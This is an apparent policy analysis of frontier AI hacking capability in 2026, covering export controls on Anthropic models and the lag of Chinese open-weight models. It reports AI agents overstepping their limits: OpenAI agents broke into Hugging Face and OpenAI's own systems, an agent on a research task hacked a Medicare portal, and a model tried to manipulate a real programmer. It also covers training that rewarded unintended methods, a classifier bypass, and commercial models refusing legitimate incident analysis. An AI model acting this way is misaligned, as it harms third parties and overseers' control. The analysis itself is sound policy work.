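They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers the public.

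This incident provides some of the evidence about capability that AISI's simulations could not. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a working company with security staff and detection software, moved between its systems over a weekend and took data. But hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI was running them without the safeguards it applies to customers, so a criminal with one account couldn't necessarily do the same. Hugging Face also noticed the agents, which fits Irregular's finding that models are still mediocre at hiding.

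METR's numbers are more reliable than its account of motives. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the later events of 19 July, when agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for the company's security monitoring.

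OpenAI had several chances to stop this. A team noticed agents using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty then decided to let the test continue. OpenAI's investigation also found that the company had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting results by unintended methods, which may have taught them to look for ways around obstacles.

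### The Medicare portal and other unsanctioned attacks

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It was researching medical spending at OpenAI's request, not as part of a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent broke in after failing to get unpublished data from one agency. Like the agents in the Hugging Face attack, it was an internal model without the usual safeguards.

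The damage was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file.

The delay was more serious. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It sent the report by email to a public inbox for security tips. Nobody at the agency read the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. If the agent had opened a way into a more important system, other attackers would have had nearly three months to find it.

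Other organisations have had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI staff ran seven models 122 times between 25 and 28 July and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In one, Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer.

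Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but these were hacking exercises, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this when asked to write a report. The Medicare case shows that it can happen on an ordinary task, but nobody has published how many similar tasks ended without trouble. OpenAI found that break-in while reviewing what it called "billions" of agent runs, and at that scale even a very low rate would produce a steady number of incidents.

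### Two dangers with different remedies

Someone who misuses a model needs access to it, through an account or a downloaded copy. Customer checks, delayed release and safeguards that block dangerous requests can make misuse harder. These measures would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins, because the agents were already running inside the company that built them.

To keep its own agents from attacking others, a developer has to isolate them properly, halt a test when an alarm goes off and avoid rewarding them for cheating. It also has to warn victims quickly. The June executive order deals mainly with the release of models, so it doesn't cover most of this. Two models were involved in the Hugging Face attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the White House had asked OpenAI weeks earlier to limit the launch of a model from the same family. The other, which OpenAI considers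 the main driver of the attack, was a research model used only internally. The FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal use, the September accord and Emil Michael's early-warning system address the danger from a developer's own agents more directly.

The remedies can also conflict, because safeguards that can't distinguish attackers from victims slow both down, and victims are usually under more time pressure. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of attack code. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

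### What the vulnerability statistics show

People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to figures from the security firm VulnCheck. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

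Even if attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit rises as more flaws are recorded. If they exploit 1.4% of the flaws recorded in a year, that is 700 out of 50,000 or 1,400 out of 100,000. Security teams have to deal with the number of exploited flaws, which has roughly doubled.

The share of flaws exploited held steady as the total doubled, which suggests that attackers' capacity grew along with the number of flaws, and AI is a plausible reason. If attackers had only had enough skilled people to exploit 700 flaws a year, the share would have fallen to 0.7%. But the share should have risen sharply if AI had made exploits almost effortless to write and attackers wanted all they could get. So far, the figures look more like steady growth in attacks than a sudden catastrophe.

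This picture could be misleading for several reasons. It takes time to notice that someone is using a flaw, so the number for late 2026 will probably rise. A flaw that spies used against one embassy also counts the same as one that criminals used against ten thousand companies. Many of the newly recorded flaws had been in the software for years. Recording them doesn't make the software less safe, and it is the first step towards repairing them.

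### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Anthropic said in its announcement that it started Project Glasswing in the hope of "giving defenders a durable advantage". So far, the project has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck looked at Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 (about 4%) marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

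The 4% probably understates the project's value. Maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and they may repair the most dangerous flaws first. Attackers also can't use an unrepaired flaw until they find it themselves, but they may soon have the tools to do so. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If repairs take longer than the current gap, attackers will be able to search for the same flaws with a model they can run privately.

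The delay comes mostly from work that people do. Anthropic has human experts check serious findings before it reports them, so that maintainers get fewer false alarms. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then write and test the repairs. Models could speed up much of this, but maintainers still have to trust the result enough to release it.

Even a released patch creates a short-term danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out that a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that many users haven't yet patched. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports their finding that Mythos can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks.

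Suppose a company installs each security update 30 days after its release. If attackers need three weeks from the release to write an exploit, the company is exposed for nine days. If they need a few hours, it is exposed for almost the whole 30 days, more than three times as long. Installing updates within a few days would remove most of the added risk, but hospitals and factories often can't do that without shutting equipment down.

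Defenders also benefit from these abilities. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search its own research platform for security flaws. It found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days.

The defenders' main long-term advantage is that they can search their software before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues expect that models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automatic testing tools did, though they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". The curl result gives this some support. After several rounds of AI searching, even Mythos found almost nothing new, so it may be possible to eliminate most of a program's easily found flaws. But curl has unusually diligent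 maintainers. Plenty of old software has no maintainers at all, and its users may have no way to repair it.

For now, attackers probably gain more than defenders where repairs are slow, and defenders gain more where a company controls its own software and can update it quickly. A large cloud provider may therefore become more secure in the same year that a rural hospital becomes more vulnerable. Cairncross's pilot projects for rural hospitals address the right problem, but they are tiny compared with the number of organisations in that position.

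### Evidence that could change minds

Officials who want tighter restrictions should become less worried if the best models keep failing against networks with active defenders. AISI is building tests that include such defenders. If people kept finding more flaws but attackers exploited fewer, that would also suggest that defenders were winning. If a small criminal group used a public model to take over a well-defended company without inside help, the case for restricting access would become much stronger.

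Sacks's argument for speed would be much stronger if maintainers fixed most of the flaws reported to them within the 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up. If the share they fix stays near 4%, a longer American lead will mainly add to the number of reported flaws that remain unfixed.

Supporters of a legal regulator can already cite the summer's incidents, in which some of the most experienced AI companies in the world lost control of their agents. Voluntary promises would look more adequate if AI companies ran a similar number of tests over the next year without their agents reaching anyone else's computers, and if outside auditors could confirm it. Another 83-day delay in telling a victim would be strong evidence that such promises are inadequate.

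## Does restricting American models keep the capability from rival states?

Denying foreigners access to an American model helps only until a rival state has one as good. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. The ban lasted 18 days, and results published since then give a fair idea of how much a longer one could have achieved.

### The June 2026 export controls

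On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

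Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

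The two sides disagree about what happened next. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to repair the safeguard or withdraw the model, and that it refused. He described the bypass as allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

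At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and switched both models off for everyone.

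Anthropic's engineers talked with officials for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

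### Why a rule about nationality shut the models down worldwide

The Commerce Department has fairly often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. Sending a private letter to one exporter is much faster than writing a rule and inviting public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters often come before a broader public rule. But chipmakers know who their customers are, and the earlier letters usually named the buyers of concern, while the June letter covered every foreign person in the world.

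Under export law, a foreign engineer on a work visa in Seattle is a foreign person, while a colleague with permanent residence is not. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell them apart, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped neither. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, so one business account may carry requests from hundreds of employees unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties and had an evening to comply, so turning everything off was the safe choice. It has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect nationality data, according to HSF Kramer. A future order might therefore affect only foreign persons.

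Lutnick relied on two powers. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that it had never been used before. The second covers items that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The government said it acted because it feared those services would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this fear had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but the law firm found no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for Canadians.

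The harder legal question is whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A customer sends text to an American data centre and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

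The government's best reply is that if a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model from enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then selling those answers gradually exports the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules already deal with a similar case. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export.

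Rozenshtein suggests instead that a model's answers might be controlled technology when they contain information needed to build something on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. This could cover working exploit code but seems unlikely to cover a summary of a lease. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the whole model. Rozenshtein still thought the department's authority was at least plausible, but he would not say the same of the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the controls on 23 June, a week before they ended.

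Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar concerns in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, who would decide when access could resume, and whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires for emerging technologies.

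Whether other models have the same capability matters most for the precedent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two policies that the letter could represent. The government might control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or it might control any model with a sensitive ability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. The narrower policy requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the broader one, which is easier to run. Hoefer acknowledges that the broader policy has some justification, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. That argument is strong for open weights but weaker for a model on Anthropic's own servers, which the company had just shown it could switch off within hours.

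### What the shutdown achieved and cost

Fable came back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. How much the letter contributed to these changes depends on what Anthropic said in the disputed telephone calls. If Anthropic refused to fix the problem, the letter forced the repair, but if it only asked for written evidence, two weeks of ordinary cooperation might have achieved the same result.

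It is harder to show that the shutdown kept anything from China. Anthropic tried the Amazon tasks on other models, and several found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tried could produce the one exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the department lifted the controls after reviewing the evidence with the company, which it would have been unlikely to do if Fable had provided a capability that other models lacked.

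Officials could not have known all this on 12 June. Those classifiers guarded a model with Mythos's abilities, and one bypass suggested that there might be others. There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it, though Hoefer warns that it came from a single source, and Anthropic says that nobody raised the matter with it. A short pause to assess the bypass is defensible on those grounds, but a nationality rule is an odd way to get one. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a British hospital's security team lost access to the model.

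The harm to defenders was the most obvious. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts protested that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". American suppliers also lost some of their reputation for reliability. On the second weekend of the shutdown, people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for matching an older Claude model at agentic work, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). GLM-5.2 would probably have drawn attention anyway. The think tank CEPA argues that European and Asian customers began looking for "less erratic sources". That is plausible, but it would take sales figures to show whether any loss of business lasted more than a couple of weeks.

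Not everyone read the order as an abuse. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) suggests that it might reflect a legitimate security concern, whether handled well or badly. It rejects the idea that Washington deliberately pulled a "kill switch" on its allies, though allied governments took note. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of any trusted procedure or proportionate remedy. Officials might, for instance, have required Anthropic to turn off Fable's answers to security questions until it had fixed the classifier, while leaving the model available for other work.

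### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Even if the department had never lifted the June controls, they might not have kept comparable capability from China. The Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of Kimi and Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well and that neither finished the institute's hardest network. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

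A permanent, perfectly enforced ban would have denied foreigners this level of skill for 142 to 171 days, depending on when in November the weights came out. The actual shutdown covered a little over a tenth of that period. A Chinese agency with early access to Moonshot's work would have waited less.

Measurements beyond that one pair of models show similar gaps. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones in general ability by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

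| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
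| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and Mythos 5, simulated networks | 5 to 6 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the longer figure may better reflect the lag in general ability.

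The lag also varies by skill. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on one benchmark) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0% on another). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 still built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers.

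All these estimates measure the gap between release dates, which can understate the American lead. If an American company finishes a model in March but holds it back until June, a Chinese equivalent released in October looks four months behind instead of seven. The delay also uses up three of those seven months before most defenders get the model. Holding a model back slows a rival only if the rival would have learned something from its release.

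### What a few months are worth

The earlier patching illustration for Executive Order 14409 gives a rough idea of how much the lag helps defenders. It assumes that patches take 14 days to prepare and that half of the remaining systems are repaired every 60 days. If repairs start on the day the American model appears, the share of systems still unpatched when attackers get an equivalent model is as follows.

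| Lag before an equivalent model | Still unpatched when it arrives |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 29% |
| 7 months | 10% |
| 10 months | 4% |

On these assumptions, a four-month lag leaves about eight times as many systems vulnerable as a ten-month lag, because each extra month reduces the remaining number by roughly 30%. Even an imperfect restriction is therefore worth having, provided that maintainers use the time to patch. If they fix as small a share of reported flaws as Anthropic's public ledger suggests, the extra months will make little difference.

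People patching their systems need to worry about how skilled attackers have become. Once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos 5, restricting Mythos 5 no longer protects an unpatched clinic. An intelligence agency competing with its Chinese counterpart cares more about who is ahead. By December Anthropic had better models than Mythos 5, so the United States could still be half a year ahead even after others matched its June capability. Officials who want the lead for their own operations can therefore consider a rolling restriction a success while the people who run hospital networks think it has failed. Sacks's worry that rules will make the United States lose the race with China is also about the lead.

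Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and the figures support this. The evidence is more favorable to the controls on the more modest aim of delaying that spread.

### Copying a model through its answers

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot in the summer of distilling an Anthropic model. If Chinese companies depend on copying, restricting access would do much more than keep the capability from China for five months, because it would also slow the next Chinese model.

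Chinese companies have a good reason to copy better models, because those models' answers are a cheap substitute for experiments that a poorer company can't afford to run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

How well copies perform is less clear. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that distilled models look comparable on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The Decoder thought that Kimi K3's results in July fitted this pattern, since it did poorly at writing exploits. But *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security researcher's post, reports that GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus on a private test of finding and exploiting real flaws, one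 of which let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. If GLM-5.1 was distilled from Opus, it must also have learned something elsewhere. If Moonshot did copy, Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the autumn are also evidence that copying does not leave a permanent weakness in hacking.

Anthropic's classifiers make Fable's hacking skill hard to copy directly. When they block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, so someone harvesting exploits gets the weaker model's work. But Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability emerged during later training, and did not say it had set out to copy that ability. If hacking skill mostly follows from programming skill, a rival can collect millions of harmless programming answers and develop much of the hacking skill on its own. Preventing that would mean restricting the whole model, as Lutnick did, and giving up most of its foreign customers.

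A nationality rule is also easy to evade. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used ordinary commercial accounts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a company can hardly enforce such a rule account by account.

### Stealing the model

Theft would eliminate the lag. A spy who stole the weights on the day training ended would have the model before American customers did, and a ban on foreign access would make no difference.

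The file is large but still practical to steal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. An American model of the same size, stored at one byte per parameter, would take up 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit line could transfer in a little over six hours. Developers can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that a theft would take weeks and be more likely to be noticed.

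The quoted parts of the NSA's December warning about foreign spies described no particular theft, so outsiders can't say whether one has happened. A Chinese model closely matched Mythos 5 five months later, but that isn't evidence of theft, since Chinese developers have been about that far behind for years. The possibility of theft still affects where officials should put their effort, because restricting who can use a model would mainly inconvenience customers if its weights were poorly guarded.

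### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Anyone who steals or copies a model still needs chips to run it, and a developer needs many more to train the next one. For years the US government barred shipments of the best American chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

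The licence applies to the chip, a physical object that somebody has to ship. The department therefore seems to have a stronger legal case than it did in June, when it had to argue that answering a question was an export.

This kind of control could lengthen the lag, whereas restrictions on models mostly just withhold the capability until the lag ends. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses rented chips entirely. Suppose a company releases a model every 6 months, and each arrives 5 months behind the American frontier. Its best model is 5 months behind on release day and 11 months behind just before the next release, for an average of 8 months. With only one release a year, the average rises to 11 months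 and the maximum to 17, even if each new model still arrives only 5 months behind.

That is a bigger gain than anything the June letter could have produced, but it assumes that Moonshot finds no other chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts such assumptions because of better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market, and expects people to get around any single point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that lost half its chips could train the same model about eight months later, which would still give someone trying to protect hospitals a lot of extra time.

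### American companies that use Chinese models

Capability also moves from China to the United States. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want more American open models.

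Supporters of controls can fairly cite the report's finding that companies free to use American models are choosing Chinese ones. If American businesses come to depend on models from a rival state, that state gains influence over them, and a model with a hidden fault would be in a great many products before anyone found it. But the finding also counts against the view that restricting American models keeps the capability scarce, because foreign governments that Washington cuts off can use Chinese models instead. Banning Chinese models from American infrastructure wouldn't stop attackers from using them.

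The proposed remedy also conflicts with the June policy, because people in Beijing could download any American open-weight model good enough to win back Airbnb. The government could encourage open models that are good at business tasks and poor at hacking, though it isn't clear that developers know how to separate the two.

American companies had already argued about this in July, when Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public appeals against broad limits. One, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, called for any safeguards to depend on what a model can do and who uses it. It also distinguished between using a Chinese company's service and running a downloaded model on one's own machines, which sends nothing back to China unless someone has built in a way to do so. In the other, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia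 and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the second appeal as first published, and were pressing the opposite case in Washington that week. All of these companies had money at stake. The argument about defenders has some independent support from Hugging Face's experience in July, when it needed GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack because American models refused.

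By August the administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It can regulate which of them Americans use, but it can't recall weights that a Chinese company has published.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from spreading. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because adversaries who could encrypt their messages would be harder to spy on. Companies could generally export mass-market products only if they used short keys, often of 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. An agency with a lot of computers could try them all. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while leaving the government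 a way to get the key.

The export controls on encryption failed. Woodward and Rogoyski say that knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change, and that the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. American companies had little to gain from selling weak encryption abroad when foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

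Open-weight models closely resemble 1990s encryption, because anyone can copy them for almost nothing and US rules don't bind the foreigners who publish them. But Mythos 5 is a closed model, so its users never receive a copy. Building a frontier model also takes a great many chips, whereas an encryption program was short enough to print in a book, and a competent programmer could write one from a published description. These two differences make a closed model easier to withhold than encryption was, as long as its developer keeps the weights safe.

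The old encryption controls also had a different purpose, which was to help American spies. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so the controls left ordinary foreign users less secure. A hacking model can be used for attack or defense, and a restriction that gives software makers time to fix their products can make foreigners safer too, since they run the same programs.

Strong encryption also stayed strong after it spread, so a foreign bank that obtained a good program in 1998 had most of what it needed for years, and the NSA had nothing further to withhold. AI developers, by contrast, replace their best models every few months. The US government could lose control of each model within half a year and still have a newer one to restrict.

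## Does security agencies' involvement widen support for regulation?

Rules for frontier AI have more supporters in Washington than they did in early 2025, and several of the new ones cite national security. The security agencies' contribution is hard to measure, because many groups that want rules today already wanted them before Mythos. The agencies' warnings also came in the same year as the OpenAI break-ins, widespread anger about data centres and a national election. The evidence suggests that security concerns helped start serious negotiations over a federal law, while other pressures determined the bills' provisions on the states.

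### Who wanted rules before and after Mythos

In 2025, months before Mythos, the main fight was over a House Republican proposal to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Bullock notes that the proposal would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders considered trying again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill. Members of Congress opposed this too, in a letter published by the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025).

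Some conservatives who had fought the moratorium went further in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists asked the president in May to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The conservative group Humans First organised their letter. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government. The organisations ranged from the Future of Life Institute, which worries about human extinction, to Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

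The table compares the main groups. Some of the earlier evidence concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

| Group | Around early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | For binding rules; several of their organisations had backed SB 1047 | For mandatory standards and independent audits, as in the September letter |
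| Consumer and civil-rights groups | Against the moratorium | For federal rules if states keep their powers; Public Citizen and Public Knowledge signed the September letter |
| Security-minded Republicans | Mostly for chip controls and against new rules at home; Jay Obernolte supported the moratorium | Divided; Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, while the administration prefers voluntary measures |
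| Populist conservatives | Against the moratorium, with Bannon a prominent critic | For mandatory testing and approval, as in the May letter |
| Anthropic | Asked the White House for security testing of models; opposed the moratorium | Supports voluntary vetting and has drafted a bill |
| OpenAI | Asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws | Supports voluntary vetting and has proposed a federal framework |
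| Google | Lobbied for the moratorium | Welcomed Executive Order 14409; signed the September accord |
| Meta | Lobbied for the moratorium | Signed the accord; press reports say its chief executive opposed the May order, but Meta disputes his role |
| Microsoft | Lobbied for the moratorium | Lets CAISI test its models; not on the accord's list of signatories |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, had backed SB 1047 | Signed the accord; Musk denies helping to stop the May order |
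| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, had fought SB 1047 | Divided, but OpenAI investors help fund a campaign against strict rules |
| Open-source developers | Many had opposed SB 1047 | Many want safeguards to depend on a model's abilities and use |
| State governments | Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium | California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws |

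Safety researchers, consumer groups, populists and state officials were already resisting the industry in early 2025, so the security agencies can't have won them over in 2026. The clearest changes are among Republicans in Congress, administration officials, and developers that now accept some government testing. These groups are small, but a federal law would be very hard to pass without some of them.

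"Support" also means different things in different rows of the table. Google can welcome 30 days of voluntary access while opposing a regulator that can block its products. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies even in the week Trump signed the June order.

### How security officials can bring in new supporters

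A Republican who has promised to cut regulation takes a political risk by voting for a new regulator. If the NSA's director has warned that a model can find ways into classified systems, the same vote looks like support for national defence. Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave this kind of reason for sponsoring the FRONTIER Act. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Houchin as saying that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

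A poll of Republican voters gives this idea some support. According to Kahn, the Future of Life Institute found in May that 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The mention of national security may explain why more people favoured blocking models, which is a bigger step than testing them. But the second question also told people that the model was a threat, and the institute campaigns for such rules. A better test would ask similar groups about the same power, with and without the words "national security".

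The best-documented change of mind was that of Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state laws. Trahan agreed, and wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. She had already favoured more oversight, so she didn't need persuading that AI should be regulated, but Mythos seems to have made her want a federal law enough to give up some state laws for it.

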